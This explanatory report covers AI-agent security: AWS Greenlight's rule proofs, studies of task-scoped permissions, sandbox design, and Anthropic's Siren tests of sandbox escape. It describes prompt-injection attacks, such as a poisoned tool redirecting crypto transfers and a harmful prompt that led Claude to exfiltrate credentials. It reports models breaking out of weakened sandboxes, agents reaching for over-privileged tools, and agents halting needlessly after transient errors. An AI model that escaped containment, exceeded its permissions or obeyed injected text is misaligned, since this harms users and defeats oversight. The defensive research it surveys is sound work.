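Greenlight, which is still in preview, relies on automated reasoning, according to *AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control* (Wheatley, 2026). Automated reasoning uses mathematical logic to work out what follows from a set of rules, facts and assumptions. AWS has used it for more than a decade, for example to determine who can access the resources in a customer's account.

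Pogorelec (2026), in *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules*, describes the process, which would go as follows for the refund shop:

1. Greenlight denies the agent every tool and network destination, and the shop chooses which ones to allow.
2. The shop selects material such as its refund procedure, security standards and logs of earlier tool calls.
3. A language model drafts rules from this material.
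4. Automated reasoning flags rules that conflict and finds paths to resources the agent should not reach.
5. The shop looks at which scenarios and recorded calls the rules would block, then approves or rejects them.
6. Greenlight deploys the approved rules to AgentCore Gateway or to Strands Box, an open-source sandbox for agents.

The gateway or sandbox then checks each tool call and blocks any that break a rule. Later, the shop can supply records of what the agent has done, and Greenlight proposes changes for the shop to approve.

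Drafting rules from past behavior can reveal unwritten practices, but it can also turn a bad habit into a rule. If the agent has been refunding lost parcels without checking the courier's tracking records, a rule drafted from its logs would probably not require that check.

### How two harmless permissions cause a leak

Some rules are hard to check because the harm comes from a combination of permissions. Millward (2026), in *AWS Greenlight Gives Partners A Go At AI Agent Governance*, reports that Greenlight can find such combinations. The refund agent's three tools are enough to show the problem:

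- `look_up_order` returns a customer's name and address.
- `send_message` sends an email to any address.
- `issue_refund` returns money to a card.

An agent with only the lookup tool can read customers' addresses but cannot send them, and an agent with only the message tool has no addresses to send. An agent with both can look up Ana's order and email her home address to Ben, perhaps because Ben's message contained a prompt injection.

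The order of the calls matters. If the agent uses each tool once, there are six possible orders, and in three of them it could leak the address:

| Order of calls | Could the message contain Ana's address? |
|---|---|
| Lookup, message, refund | Yes |
| Lookup, refund, message | Yes |
| Refund, lookup, message | Yes |
| Message, lookup, refund | No |
| Message, refund, lookup | No |
| Refund, message, lookup | No |

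A tester could try all six. But an agent that makes ten calls with these three tools has 3¹⁰, or 59,049, possible sequences, before counting different customers and messages. Automated reasoning avoids trying them one at a time. A program called a solver takes a logical description of the tools and rules and determines whether the rules permit any sequence that causes the forbidden result. Here, a lookup followed by a message would be enough to show that they do.

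The leak is harder to fix than to find. The shop could forbid all messages after a lookup, but then the agent could not tell Ana that the refund was on its way. The shop could instead allow messages only to email addresses that a lookup had returned, but if the agent had looked up both Ana's order and Ben's, this rule would still allow a message to Ben with Ana's address in it.

A better fix is to restrict the lookup. With the same kind of token check that protects agents' memories, the gateway could stop an agent working for Ben from looking up Ana's order. The agent would then have no address to leak, unless it remembered Ana's details from an earlier conversation.

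### What a Greenlight proof covers

A successful check proves that no sequence of calls through the specified gateway breaks the rule, provided the tools and permissions match Greenlight's description of them. This covers more than testing can, because it includes sequences that nobody thought to try. The proof has to cover every scenario in the description from the start, so Wheatley's article is misleading when it says that a policy shown to hold in one scenario can be trusted in all of them.

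AWS publishes a page of Greenlight's limitations. CBINEWS's *AWS推出Greenlight* (2026) reports how Frank Dickson, chief analyst at Dickson Research, interprets AWS's documentation. In the same article, Shashi Bellamkonda, a research director at Infotech, adds that every relevant action must pass through the checkpoint. The table applies their points to the refund shop.

| Assumption | How it could fail at the shop |
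|---|---|
| Tools report truthfully what they did | An identity check returns "verified" for an impostor, who then gets a refund |
| Calls go through the checkpoint | The agent reaches the payment company through another gateway |
| Names and values have a consistent form | A rule against refunds to a "gift card" misses a call that says "giftcard" |
| The rule or the call shows who has special authority | A rule allows managers to approve large refunds, but nothing identifies the managers |

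The second assumption is easy to overlook. Dickson points out that Greenlight's permission check applies to the runtime and gateway the customer names. It does not confirm that the agent has no access to another gateway. The shop would have to ensure this through its network settings and IAM.

Some checks also end without an answer. According to Dickson, AWS's documentation lists when this can happen and covers how the analysis handles rounding. If a check is inconclusive, the shop should treat the rule as unproved, even if the solver found no violation.

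The largest gap is between the rules and what the company wants. A language model translates the company's documents into rules, and it can misread them. Garman said at AWS's conference that mathematical logic leaves "no chance of misinterpretation" (quoted by Mzekandaba), but this applies only to the finished rules, whose symbols have one meaning, and not to the translation. If the shop's procedure says that refunds "over $500" need approval and the draft requires approval only above $5,000, the solver can prove that the agent always follows the $5,000 rule, even though that rule allows a $1,000 refund without approval.

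Dickson says that mathematics can show that a rulebook is consistent, but not that it is correct. Many companies' real rules are in folders, the memories of experienced staff or unrecorded exceptions. Bellamkonda adds that several departments have to agree on the rules first. Software can enforce a refund limit set by a finance department, but a person has to interpret an instruction to use good judgment with upset customers.

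### The error-rate argument

Garman argued for Greenlight with a calculation about long runs. If an agent makes an error in 0.1% of its steps, the chance that it completes 1,000 steps without one is

0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.368

or 36.8%, if errors are independent and each one is fatal. Other assumptions give very different results at the same error rate:

| Assumption about errors | Chance that 1,000 steps succeed |
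|---|---|
| Independent, every error fatal | 36.8% |
| Errors come in groups of five, every group fatal | 81.9% |
| Independent, one error in ten fatal | 90.5% |

Errors can come in groups because one misunderstanding often affects several steps. An agent that misreads an order number will probably use the wrong number in its next few calls. Many errors are also harmless or easy to correct, such as a mistyped lookup that returns no order. Garman's assumptions may therefore make the problem look worse than it is for many jobs, although a single error can do serious damage when an agent moves money.

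Greenlight addresses only some of these errors. Preethi C N, who runs AgentCore at AWS, told Millward that the service offers "100 percent enforcement instead of the 99.9 percent enforcement". That figure is how often the gateway applies the rules, not how often the agent completes its work correctly. If half of the agent's errors broke a rule and the agent recovered each time the gateway blocked one, the error rate would fall to 0.05% and the chance of success would rise from 36.8% to 60.6%. If the agent gave up after each blocked call, the chance would stay at 36.8%, although the failures would do less damage.

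The remaining errors are those no rule forbids. For example, if the agent misreads order 4417 as order 4471 and refunds the wrong customer $38, the call is still within the limit and the budget. A rule that ties each order to the signed-in customer would catch this mistake, but only if someone thought to write it.

### Analysts' assessments

AWS's press release *亚马逊云科技推出Amazon Greenlight 让企业真正信任AI Agent* calls Greenlight the first service of its kind. Dickson partly disagrees because AgentCore Policy already enforces rules outside the agent, and Microsoft released an open-source toolkit for doing so in April 2026. Dickson thinks Greenlight's real advance is that it checks the rules themselves before they reach an agent. Greenlight analyzes the possible orders of tool calls, supports rules that depend on earlier steps, and finds permissions that are dangerous only in combination.

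Bellamkonda sees a benefit in rules over human approval, because people who review every action eventually miss something, but asks what happens when an agent tries something no rule covers. Greenlight partly addresses this by blocking tools and destinations that the owner has not approved. The harder case is an unexpected use of an approved tool, such as a refund message that promises a customer free delivery for life.

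The market research firm IDC describes Greenlight as a move toward fixed rules for probabilistic systems, according to Millward. IDC expects consultants to sell sets of rules for regulated industries. The investment bank Morgan Stanley says the service could help companies use agents for longer tasks with fewer errors. Greenlight had been in preview for only a few days when these forecasts were made, and none of the analysts reports a measured reduction in errors. Most of the customers that AWS names are planning to use Greenlight or evaluating it. One of them, the mortgage technology company LoanLogics, wants proof that its agents follow lenders' rules and a record of why each decision was made.

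Greenlight does not yet support work that passes between several agents, although AWS plans to add this. AWS has also not said whether customers can export their rules to another provider, so a company that writes hundreds of rules may find it expensive to leave.

Dickson advises companies to run new rules in log-only mode first and to make a named person responsible for each one, as they would for firewall rules. Greenlight reports some results as verified under certain assumptions, and Dickson would have the company check each assumption. Dickson would also keep a person involved in any irreversible action until the company trusts the rules. For the shop, this could mean every refund, though the shop might accept the risk on a $38 kettle to avoid making customers wait.

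## Experiments on granting permissions task by task

The refund agent has the same role, gateway rules and budget for every task, so it has permission to send money even when a customer only asks about a delivery date. Several researchers have tried giving agents a smaller set of permissions for each task, and have measured how often that set is too small or too large.

*Visual Authority Drift* (2026) counts both errors as failures of least privilege. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends judging such methods by their wrongful refusals and the burden on users, as well as by the attacks they prevent.

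### Noyan's tasks, permissions and weights

*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) tested a classifier model that reads an employee's request and decides which permissions the agent gets before it starts work. The experiment used 600 requests at TechCorp, a fictional software company with six departments and a written policy.

Noyan had built this dataset for an earlier paper, *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026). A language model first wrote the requests without seeing the list of permissions. In a separate step, a model labeled each request with the fewest permissions it needs, out of 15. These include reading the issue tracker, running code and emailing people outside the company. Each permission belongs to a risk tier, which gives it a weight:

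| Risk tier | Permissions | Weight of each | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 4 | 3 | 12 |
| Medium | 8 | 2 | 16 |
| Low | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| All | 15 | | 31 |

An agent with all 15 permissions has an exposure of 31. The weights rank permissions by risk but do not estimate losses. Permission to read the company database counts as much as three low-risk permissions, whatever the database contains.

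Writing the requests also tested the policy. The first version had 46 cases of a request needing a permission outside its department's role. Most of these requests were reasonable, and the roles were too narrow. Finance staff, for example, could not use the issue tracker. Noyan widened some roles, clarified the policy and generated the requests again, which left three such cases. The refund shop could check its agent's role in the same way, by writing out realistic tasks and listing the permissions each one needs.

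### One request through the three layers

Noyan's system grants a permission only if all three of its layers allow it. In one example, an engineer asks an agent to summarize a page in Confluence, a company wiki.

1. **Role limit.** The engineering department's role allows 13 of the 15 permissions, which reduces the exposure from 31 to 26.
2. **Classifier.** The classifier gives each permission a confidence score between 0 and 1. In the setting Noyan recommends, a high-risk permission needs a score of 0.8, a medium-risk one 0.6 and a low-risk one 0.4. Only permission to read Confluence passes. If it belongs to the lowest tier, the exposure is now 1.
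3. **Fixed prohibitions.** These remove one permission from any combination that the company considers dangerous. A single permission is not a combination, so nothing changes.

Suppose someone slips text into the request that leads the classifier to also grant database access and web requests. The engineering role allows both, so the first layer would not block either. The third layer would remove the web requests, because one of its rules forbids that combination for engineers. The agent could then read the database but not send its contents to a website.

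### Less exposure, more missing permissions

The classifier is a version of RoBERTa-large, a language model small enough for a company to run on its own computers. Noyan trained it on 500 of the requests and tested it on the other 100. Role limits alone cut the weighted exposure by 27.9% compared with giving every task all 15 permissions. Adding the classifier raised the reduction to 84.4%.

The classifier also withheld at least one needed permission in 21% of the test tasks. Adding the role limits raised this to 23%, because they blocked a needed permission in two more tasks. Noyan compared the classifier with Claude Haiku 4.5, a general-purpose model that received the list of permissions and six examples. Haiku withheld a needed permission in 11% of tasks but granted an unneeded one in 42%, while the trained classifier granted an unneeded one in 23%.

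If a company's agents handled 1,000 tasks a day and the same rates applied, the two models would give these results:

| Result per 1,000 tasks | Trained classifier | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks missing a needed permission | 210 | 110 |
| Tasks with an unneeded permission | 230 | 420 |
| Total weight of unneeded permissions | 630 | 1,120 |

A task can appear in both of the first two rows, since a model can grant the wrong permission and withhold the right one. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) reports that frontier models also made both errors on AuthBench, a benchmark for coding agents.

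A task that lacks a permission fails or waits until a person grants it. At two minutes each, 210 such tasks would take seven hours of staff time a day, and 110 would take less than four. The trained classifier causes 100 more interruptions but avoids 490 units of unneeded exposure. If an interruption costs the company $1, using the classifier is worthwhile only if each unit causes more than about 20 cents of expected harm. That might be true for agents that can read medical records, but probably not for agents that can only look up parcels.

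### Noyan's own standard

Before the experiment, Noyan set a standard for using the system to block access in a real company. Fewer than 10% of tasks could lack a needed permission, and precision had to be at least 0.90. Precision is the share of granted permissions that the tasks needed, which Noyan calculated for each permission and then averaged. Noyan tried six sets of thresholds on each model:

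| Thresholds (high/medium/low risk) | Classifier: tasks under-granted | Classifier: precision | Haiku: tasks under-granted | Haiku: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5/0.3/0.1 | 16% | 0.832 | 10% | 0.697 |
| 0.6/0.4/0.2 | 18% | 0.885 | 11% | 0.816 |
| 0.5 for all | 22% | 0.898 | 11% | 0.848 |
| 0.7/0.5/0.3 | 21% | 0.897 | 11% | 0.842 |
| 0.8/0.6/0.4 | 21% | 0.915 | 14% | 0.865 |
| 0.8 for all | 27% | 0.941 | 22% | 0.895 |

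No setting met both conditions. The trained classifier reached the required precision in two settings, but in both its under-grant rate was more than twice the limit. Haiku met neither condition in any setting, though it came close to meeting each.

Noyan also tested a hybrid that uses a fixed list instead of the classifier for decisions about outside email. This raised precision from 0.915 to 0.940 and reduced under-grants from 21% to 18%. The remaining under-grants were spread over twelve permissions, so fixing one more permission would not have eliminated them.

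Noyan concludes that the permissions are too coarse. A single permission covers reading any data in the database, from product names to customers' payment details, and it accounted for a quarter of the over-grants. Splitting it by sensitivity could reduce over-grants, but a longer list of permissions gives a classifier more chances to leave one out, and under-grants were the reason the classifier didn't meet the standard.

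### How reliable the figures are

The 84.4% figure counts every permission removed, including those the task needed, so a system that granted nothing would score 100% without finishing any work. In Noyan's own results, adding role limits to the classifier raised the score from 84.2% to 84.4%, and the whole increase came from the two tasks that lost a needed permission.

A classifier that made no errors would score only about 85%, because the tasks need some permissions. The trained classifier scored nearly as high, despite both granting unneeded permissions and withholding needed ones. The score understates how good it is at removing excess access. The permissions it granted unnecessarily had an average weight of only 0.53 per task, so it removed about 98% of the unnecessary exposure. Its weakness is withholding access that tasks need.

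The under-grant rate is uncertain because there were only 100 test tasks. A result of 21% is compatible with a true rate of about 14% to 30%, or 140 to 300 of the 1,000 daily tasks. The labels also contain errors. A reviewer independently labeled 60 of the tasks, then resolved the differences between those labels and the model's. The model's labels exactly matched the resolved ones in 85% of these tasks, so about one task in seven had at least one wrong label. Some of the classifier's decisions may therefore have been wrongly counted as mistakes or as successes.

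Some tasks have no single correct label. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) examined the permission tables that Microsoft and Google publish. On Microsoft Graph, Microsoft's interface to its office services, 29.8–33.3% of tasks had more than one minimal set of permissions, and those sets allowed different operations. The same was true of 3.2% of tasks on Google's services. The refund agent, for instance, might be able to confirm a lost parcel from either the courier's records or the customer's emails. Under a label that lists only the courier's records, email access would count as an over-grant.

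All 600 requests were honest, so the experiment did not measure resistance to attack. Noyan acknowledges that the classifier will grant too many permissions if someone poisons the task description. In the worst case, the agent gets every permission its role allows, except prohibited combinations. Employees write the requests at TechCorp, but customers write them at the refund shop. A customer who knew how the classifier worked could mention a refund in a question about delivery and get the agent permission to pay. The shop could avoid this by basing permissions on something the customer can't write, such as a case type set by a clerk.

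Noyan checked whether each task had the permissions in its label, but no agent carried out the tasks, so the experiment didn't test whether an agent could finish with those permissions. Real tasks can also turn out to need more permissions than they did at the start. Noyan gives the example of an agent that needs only the issue tracker to look into an alert, then finds that it must read the source code and run it. The classifier receives only the first request, so it must either grant too much at the start or leave the agent stuck partway through.

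### What the fixed prohibitions added and blocked

The third layer had three rules. Two stopped an agent that could read the database from also making web requests or emailing outsiders. The other stopped an agent that could read uploaded files from making web requests. Noyan exempted departments from the database rules where the company's policy allowed the combination. Analysts, for example, may fetch outside data for their reports.

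These rules had no effect when added to the role limits and the classifier. The exposure score stayed at 84.4% because the classifier never granted a prohibited combination in the test. Without the exemptions, the rules acted on seven tasks and were wrong in six. Under-grants rose from 23% to 28%, yet the exposure score improved to 85.0% because the wrongly removed permissions counted as gains.

Noyan argues that such a test undervalues a safety layer meant for times when the others fail. The next test therefore assumed that an attacker had bypassed the classifier and applied the rules to each department's full role. Three departments' roles contained a prohibited combination:

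| Department | Exposure of the role | Exposure after the rules | Legitimate tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | 26 | 23 | 9 of 150 (6.0%) |
| Data and Analytics | 22 | 19 | 28 of 90 (31.1%) |
| Security | 26 | 23 | 20 of 90 (22.2%) |

The rules removed between 11.5% and 13.6% of these roles' exposure and blocked 57 legitimate tasks. Of those tasks, 56 did not use both permissions in the prohibited pair. All 28 blocked analyst tasks needed web requests but no uploaded files. The rule still blocked them because every department's role includes permission to read uploaded files.

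Noyan proposes applying the prohibitions while the agent works. The agent could keep both permissions, but using one would prevent it from using the other. Nearly all the blocked tasks could then run, though Noyan has not tested this. The policy engine would need a record of earlier calls, as AWS's Dogwood has, and the agent would again hold credentials that an attacker might steal.

### AgentBound's permission lists for tool servers

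*AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) sets permissions for tools instead of tasks. The MCP servers that supply these tools often run with the same access as the computer's user. AgentBound gives each server a list of permissions, modeled on those of Android apps, such as reading files or using the network. Software outside the server enforces the list. When the server runs, the user also approves specifics, such as which folder it may read or which web address it may contact.

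Writing such lists by hand is slow, so Bühler and colleagues had language models draft them. One model read a server's code and documentation and wrote five drafts, and a second model merged these into a final list. The team generated lists for 296 popular servers and checked some of them in two ways.

First, they sent 96 lists to the servers' developers. Seventeen developers accepted theirs, four rejected theirs, four were still discussing them, and the other 71 did not reply. The reported accuracy of 80.9% is the share who accepted among the 21 developers who had accepted or rejected their lists. Developers who find a list obviously wrong may be more or less likely to reply than others, so the missing replies could move the figure either way.

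Second, two of the researchers wrote permission lists for 48 servers by hand. The generated lists matched theirs in 787 of 816 decisions about single permissions, or 96.5%, but only 28 of the 48 lists matched completely. Of the 29 differences, 23 were permissions that the generated list left out, and a server can fail if it lacks just one. As in Noyan's experiment, a low error rate for single permissions led to a much higher error rate for complete sets.

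To test how well AgentBound blocks attacks, Bühler and colleagues used it to run 14 malicious or vulnerable servers from two public collections. It blocked all the attacks for eight servers and some for a ninth. One of the blocked servers claimed to look up places on Google Maps but secretly switched to an attacker's address. Its list of permissions allowed it to contact only Google's address, so the connection failed.

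The successful attacks stayed within the permissions. In one, a tool for telling the time contained a hidden instruction to redirect the agent's cryptocurrency transfers. The transfer tool still contacted a permitted network address, and only the recipient changed. A refund to the wrong card would also be allowed, because the request would still go to the payment company.

For these attack tests, the researchers wrote the lists by hand or checked the generated ones first, so the results show only what a correct list can block. AgentBound added less than a millisecond to each operation on average, but Bühler and colleagues did not measure how many tasks agents completed under it. They tested how accurate the lists were separately from how well the lists blocked attacks, so they have no figure comparable to Noyan's 21%.

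AgentBound is also less precise than a classifier that chooses permissions for each task. The refund tool's server would always have permission to contact the payment company, even when a customer asked only about a delivery date.

### Elastic least privilege

Noyan's classifier and AgentBound restrict the agent from outside. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, propose also showing the agent what permissions its choices require. The agent starts with a small set and can borrow more for a limited time, within bounds its owner sets. Each borrowed permission uses part of a budget that refills gradually. When the budget runs out, the agent loses everything it has borrowed.

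The price depends on how powerful the permission is and how close the session is to a forbidden combination. In the proposal's example, reading has a power of 1, writing 3 and administration 9. No session may combine untrusted input, sensitive data and the ability to change or contact something outside. If *f* is the fraction of that combination already present, then

cost per minute = total power of borrowed permissions × 1/(1 − *f*)

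Suppose an agent has read public comments, which are untrusted input, and needs to repair some public code. One of the three elements is present, so *f* is 1/3 and the multiplier is 1.5. Borrowing permission to read the code uses 1 × 1.5 = 1.5 units of the agent's budget a minute. Permission to write it as well adds the second element, which raises the multiplier to 3 and the total to (1 + 3) × 3 = 12 units a minute. An agent that wants to save its budget would therefore read first, ask for write access only when it has found the fault, and give up both permissions when it is done, though repeated requests use extra units.

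In a simulation of this example, the careful agent used 93 units and held write access for six minutes. Requesting both permissions for 20 minutes at the start would have used 240 units. Parkinson and colleagues chose the numbers to illustrate the idea, so the simulation is not evidence that real agents would behave this way.

Applied as written, the proposal's ban on combining untrusted input, sensitive data, and external changes would stop the refund agent from paying anyone. The agent reads a customer's message, which is untrusted, and the order record, which is sensitive, and a refund is an external change. The proposal does allow the owner to approve an exception each time, or a trusted process to pass cleaned data to a separate session. The shop could have one session extract only the order number from the message, and a second session, which never sees the message, look up the order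 and pay the refund.

### Whether agents respond to visible privilege

*Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues, 2026) tested only the proposal's visible costs, without a budget or enforcement. It used a benchmark of 544 simulated tasks from *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026). Each task comes with three ordinary tools and three with more privilege than necessary, and any of the six can complete it. The first call to each ordinary tool fails with a temporary error, but a second call works.

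These errors matter because agents often respond to them by choosing a more powerful tool. Yang and colleagues found that six of eleven models used such a tool too early in more than 30% of tasks. GPT-5.2 did so five times as its first choice, 13 times after one ordinary tool had failed, and 35 times after two had failed.

Parkinson and colleagues ran eight models on the tasks. In one version, they ended each tool's description with a note such as "administer, cost 9/10". In another, they instructed the model to use the least privilege necessary and to retry a failed tool before choosing a stronger one. A third version combined the two.

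The notes alone reduced early use of powerful tools, from 38.4% to 19.1% for Qwen3.5-397B, a large model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Notes in the same format about response times rather than privilege did not reduce it for any model. But most of the improvement was only a delay. In a task about publishing an article, Qwen3.5 with no notes tried one ordinary tool and then used a powerful one. With the notes, it tried all three ordinary tools once before using the same powerful tool. It retried the first tool, which then worked, only when it had both the notes and the instruction.

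The table compares five of the models with no help and with both the notes and the instruction:

| Model | Used a powerful tool at any point | Completed the task without one | Completed the task in any way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 77.2% → 39.3% | 18.8% → 51.1% | 96.0% → 90.4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 87.3% → 57.0% | 5.5% → 30.7% | 92.8% → 87.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 16.0% → 2.4% | 50.9% → 65.8% | 66.9% → 68.2% |
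| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.9% → 3.3% | 11.9% → 20.0% | 19.9% → 23.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.9% → 2.0% | 69.1% → 51.8% | 82.0% → 53.9% |

Qwen3.5 and Kimi behaved much more safely, but their completion rates fell by about five percentage points. Llama appeared safer partly because it often called tools that did not exist and so failed to do the work. Claude rarely used a powerful tool, but it usually stopped after the temporary errors and reported the problem. That is safe, but at the refund shop a clerk would have to take over most cases whenever the order system had a brief fault. For Claude and GPT-5.2, the instruction alone worked better than the combination, raising safe completion to 30.0% and 68.9%, respectively.

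The costs in the notes separated the ordinary tools from the powerful ones in every task, which made the test favorable to the notes in that respect. When the researchers replaced 30% of the costs with random numbers for two smaller models, most of the benefit remained. But a model that follows notes this readily can also follow a false one, so the shop would have to write the notes itself rather than accept them from the tool's supplier. Even with both kinds of help, Qwen3.5 used an unnecessarily powerful tool in 39.3% of tasks. The shop can prevent this entirely for any tool the agent never needs by withholding that tool.

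## Sandboxes, network limits and human approval

Withholding a tool helps only if the agent cannot do the same thing another way. The refund agent's three tools don't run code, but suppose the shop adds one that does, so that the agent can process spreadsheets of goods returned by wholesale customers. The agent could then write a program that opens files or contacts other computers, and a rule on the refund tool would not cover that program.

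Containment limits what such code can reach. *How we contain Claude across products*, a May 2026 post by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, prioritizes containment over training and filters because those change only what a model tends to do. On one prompt injection benchmark, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt, but 5–6% after 100 attempts that adapted to the model's responses.

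### A virtual machine for each session

AgentCore Runtime runs each session in a microVM, a small virtual machine with its own operating system kernel. The kernel is the core program that controls memory, files and devices. Containers, a lighter form of isolation, normally share the host computer's kernel, so a flaw in it can expose all of them. If a harmful spreadsheet took over the refund agent's code in one conversation, the microVM would keep that code from reaching the files and memory of other customers' conversations, but the code could still use the data and credentials of its own session.

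Storage can link sessions that are otherwise separate. In March 2026, AWS introduced a preview of session storage, which keeps up to 1 GB of files for 14 days so that an agent can stop and later resume its work. Since May, companies have also been able to attach shared file systems, which AgentCore mounts in every session. AWS suggests using them for shared prompt templates and for data that several agents work on together. But if a hijacked session could change a template, every later session that read it would receive the attacker's instructions.

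The refund agent should therefore be able to read shared templates but not change them. Anthropic's Cowork, a desktop agent for office work, has three settings for a folder: read only, read and write, and read and write without deletion. Under the third setting, an agent may still be able to replace a file's contents with nonsense.

AWS also lets customers run shell commands inside an active session, for jobs such as tests and deployments. The shop should restrict this permission as tightly as permission to change the agent's code, because these commands can probably reach the same files and credentials as the agent.

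### Agyn and secrets outside the model's container

Benkovich and Valkov (2026), in *Agyn*, describe an open-source platform that also separates the parts of a single session. Agyn runs on Kubernetes, a system for running containers across many computers. For the refund agent, it would work like this:

1. A customer's message arrives. Agyn fetches the agent's secrets and requests a new network identity for it.
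2. Kubernetes starts a pod, a group of containers that run together, for this conversation alone.
3. The agent's own program runs in the main container. The MCP servers that supply its tools run in separate containers, each with its own files and processes.
4. Agyn gives each secret only to the container that needs it. The payment key goes to the payment tool's container, so the agent never has it.
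5. After five minutes without activity, by default, Agyn stops the pod and deletes its network identity. The agent's stored files remain for the customer's next message.

A prompt injection could make the agent ask for the payment key, but the agent would have no key to reveal. A compromised courier tool could not read the payment tool's files. But the agent can still ask the payment tool to refund $38 to the wrong card, and the tool will use its key to send the money. Keeping the key secret prevents an attacker from using it elsewhere, but the gateway or the tool has to limit the size of each refund.

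Another design puts a proxy, a program that passes on network requests, between the agent and the service. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts*, from October 2025, describes a proxy for Claude Code, the company's coding agent. When the agent runs in Anthropic's cloud, its sandbox contains only a limited credential for the proxy. The proxy checks, for example, that the agent is changing the right branch of the code, then adds the real GitHub credential to the request. The shop could build a similar proxy that compares each refund with the order price before adding the payment key.

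Agyn leaves the strength of the isolation between pods to the operator's configuration, so a company that uses ordinary containers would get a weaker boundary than one that uses microVMs. Stored files outlast the pod, so harmful instructions saved in one run could return in the next. Benkovich and Valkov acknowledge that Agyn cannot yet enforce a hard spending cap.

They also compare Agyn with four other platforms, including AgentCore, and find that only Agyn has all seven features they list. Both work at the company behind Agyn, and they checked whether each platform has the features but didn't test whether those features withstand attacks. They mark AgentCore's credential isolation as "partial support or unknown", which is weak evidence that AWS customers lack this protection. The shop can get much of this protection on AWS by keeping the payment key with a tool behind the gateway.

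### Outbound network limits

An allowlist blocks the code in a sandbox from contacting any address that is not on the list. Claude Code's local sandbox denies network access by default and sends permitted traffic through a proxy outside the sandbox. Agyn also denies access by default and uses each agent's network identity to decide which services the agent can reach. AgentCore Runtime has been able to connect to a company's private network since April 2026, but this only adds a destination, so the shop would still have to block the destinations its agent doesn't need.

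Anthropic argues that network limits and file limits depend on each other. An agent with unrestricted network access can send out any key it can read, and an agent with unrestricted file access could change the system in ways that let it escape the sandbox and reach the network.

In an internal exercise at Anthropic in February 2026, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a harmful prompt that looked like routine work. Claude sent cloud credentials to an outside address in 24 of 25 runs. Because the instructions came from the user, Anthropic's defenses against prompt injection, which look for departures from what the user wants, had nothing to detect. A network limit would have blocked the transfer, and a file limit would have stopped Claude from reading the credentials.

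Data can also leak through permitted destinations. According to Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, any sandbox with outbound access can leak whatever the agent can read. For the refund agent, the obvious route is the email service, which has to accept messages to customers and would also accept one to an attacker. Allowing fewer destinations reduces the risk. If the email and payment tools run behind the gateway, the agent's own sandbox needs to reach only the gateway and the model.

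After an outside researcher reported that files could leave Cowork's sandbox through an allowed address, Anthropic changed its proxy to accept only the session's own credentials. Anthropic now treats allowing an address as allowing everything the service at that address can do.

| Layer | What it stops | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Separate machine or pod for each session | Code in one conversation reading another's files | Misuse of the session's own data, and harmful files in shared storage |
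| Separate containers for tools | A compromised tool reading the files of the agent or other tools | False or harmful results that the tool returns to the agent |
| Secrets outside the model's container | Theft of the payment key through the agent | Wrong refunds made with the payment tool |
| Outbound network limits | Data sent to an unknown server | Data sent through a permitted service |

These layers work only if someone configures them correctly. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which a misconfiguration connected supposedly offline tests to the internet and Claude models gained unauthorized access to outside systems. Anthropic notified the owners of those systems. The shop can check its own network limits by sending a request from inside the sandbox to an address that should be blocked.

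The established parts of Anthropic's sandboxes held up better than the parts it wrote itself, such as the Cowork proxy. This is a reason to use a provider's sandbox rather than build one, but customers then need to know how it works. The programmer Willison (2026) complains that sandbox products rarely come with enough documentation to judge how far to trust them, and praises Anthropic's post as an exception. Strong isolation can also hide an agent from a customer's security software. Cowork's virtual machine does this, so Anthropic lets administrators retrieve event logs afterward, which is slower than live monitoring.

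### Anthropic's tests in weakened sandboxes

If a sandbox has a fault, containment depends partly on whether the agent exploits the fault. Anthropic tested this in deliberately weakened sandboxes before it released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 39% for the older Mythos 5, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026).

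Two weeks later, Anthropic published *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O’Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026), a detailed account of a test of this kind. Models receive a routine task in a faulty sandbox, and something outside it, such as a file, a credential or a simulated internet service, would help them finish. The task may sound urgent, but it never tells the model to leave the sandbox or authorizes it to use what is outside. A second, hardened sandbox surrounds the faulty one to protect real systems. The test has 26 faulty sandboxes and more than 1,700 scenarios, according to *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统*, a Chinese news report (杨, 2026).

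Siren distinguishes between reaching outside, using what is there, and using it without reasonable authorization. Anthropic classes the last as misaligned. Mythos 5.2 and the Claude 5.5 models reached or tried to reach outside in 21–32% of scenarios, but their rate of misaligned use was 0.6–1.6%, compared with 25.8% for Mythos 5 and 12.7% for Mythos 5.1. Pogorelec reports a rate of 3.1% for Mythos 5.2, which probably belongs to the second category because it counts any use of outside credentials or files.

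Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic's Siren Test Catches Claude Slipping Out of Its Sandbox*, finds these results more reassuring than they first sound. They are reassuring about what the newer models do with what they find, but less so about whether the models stay inside the sandbox. An agent that only looks around outside its sandbox may still read private data.

The rates are useful for comparing models under the same temptation, but they don't predict how often an agent will leave its sandbox in ordinary use. That also depends on how often a real sandbox has a usable fault with something tempting beyond it, which the tests did not measure. If this were true of one session in 10,000, then at the rates Pogorelec reports, Mythos 5.2 would use outside material in about three of every million sessions, and Mythos 5 in 39. If it were true of one in 100, both numbers would be 100 times as high. Anthropic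 also ran Siren without the safeguards in its products, and the tasks gave models reasons to stray but did not include a persistent attacker.

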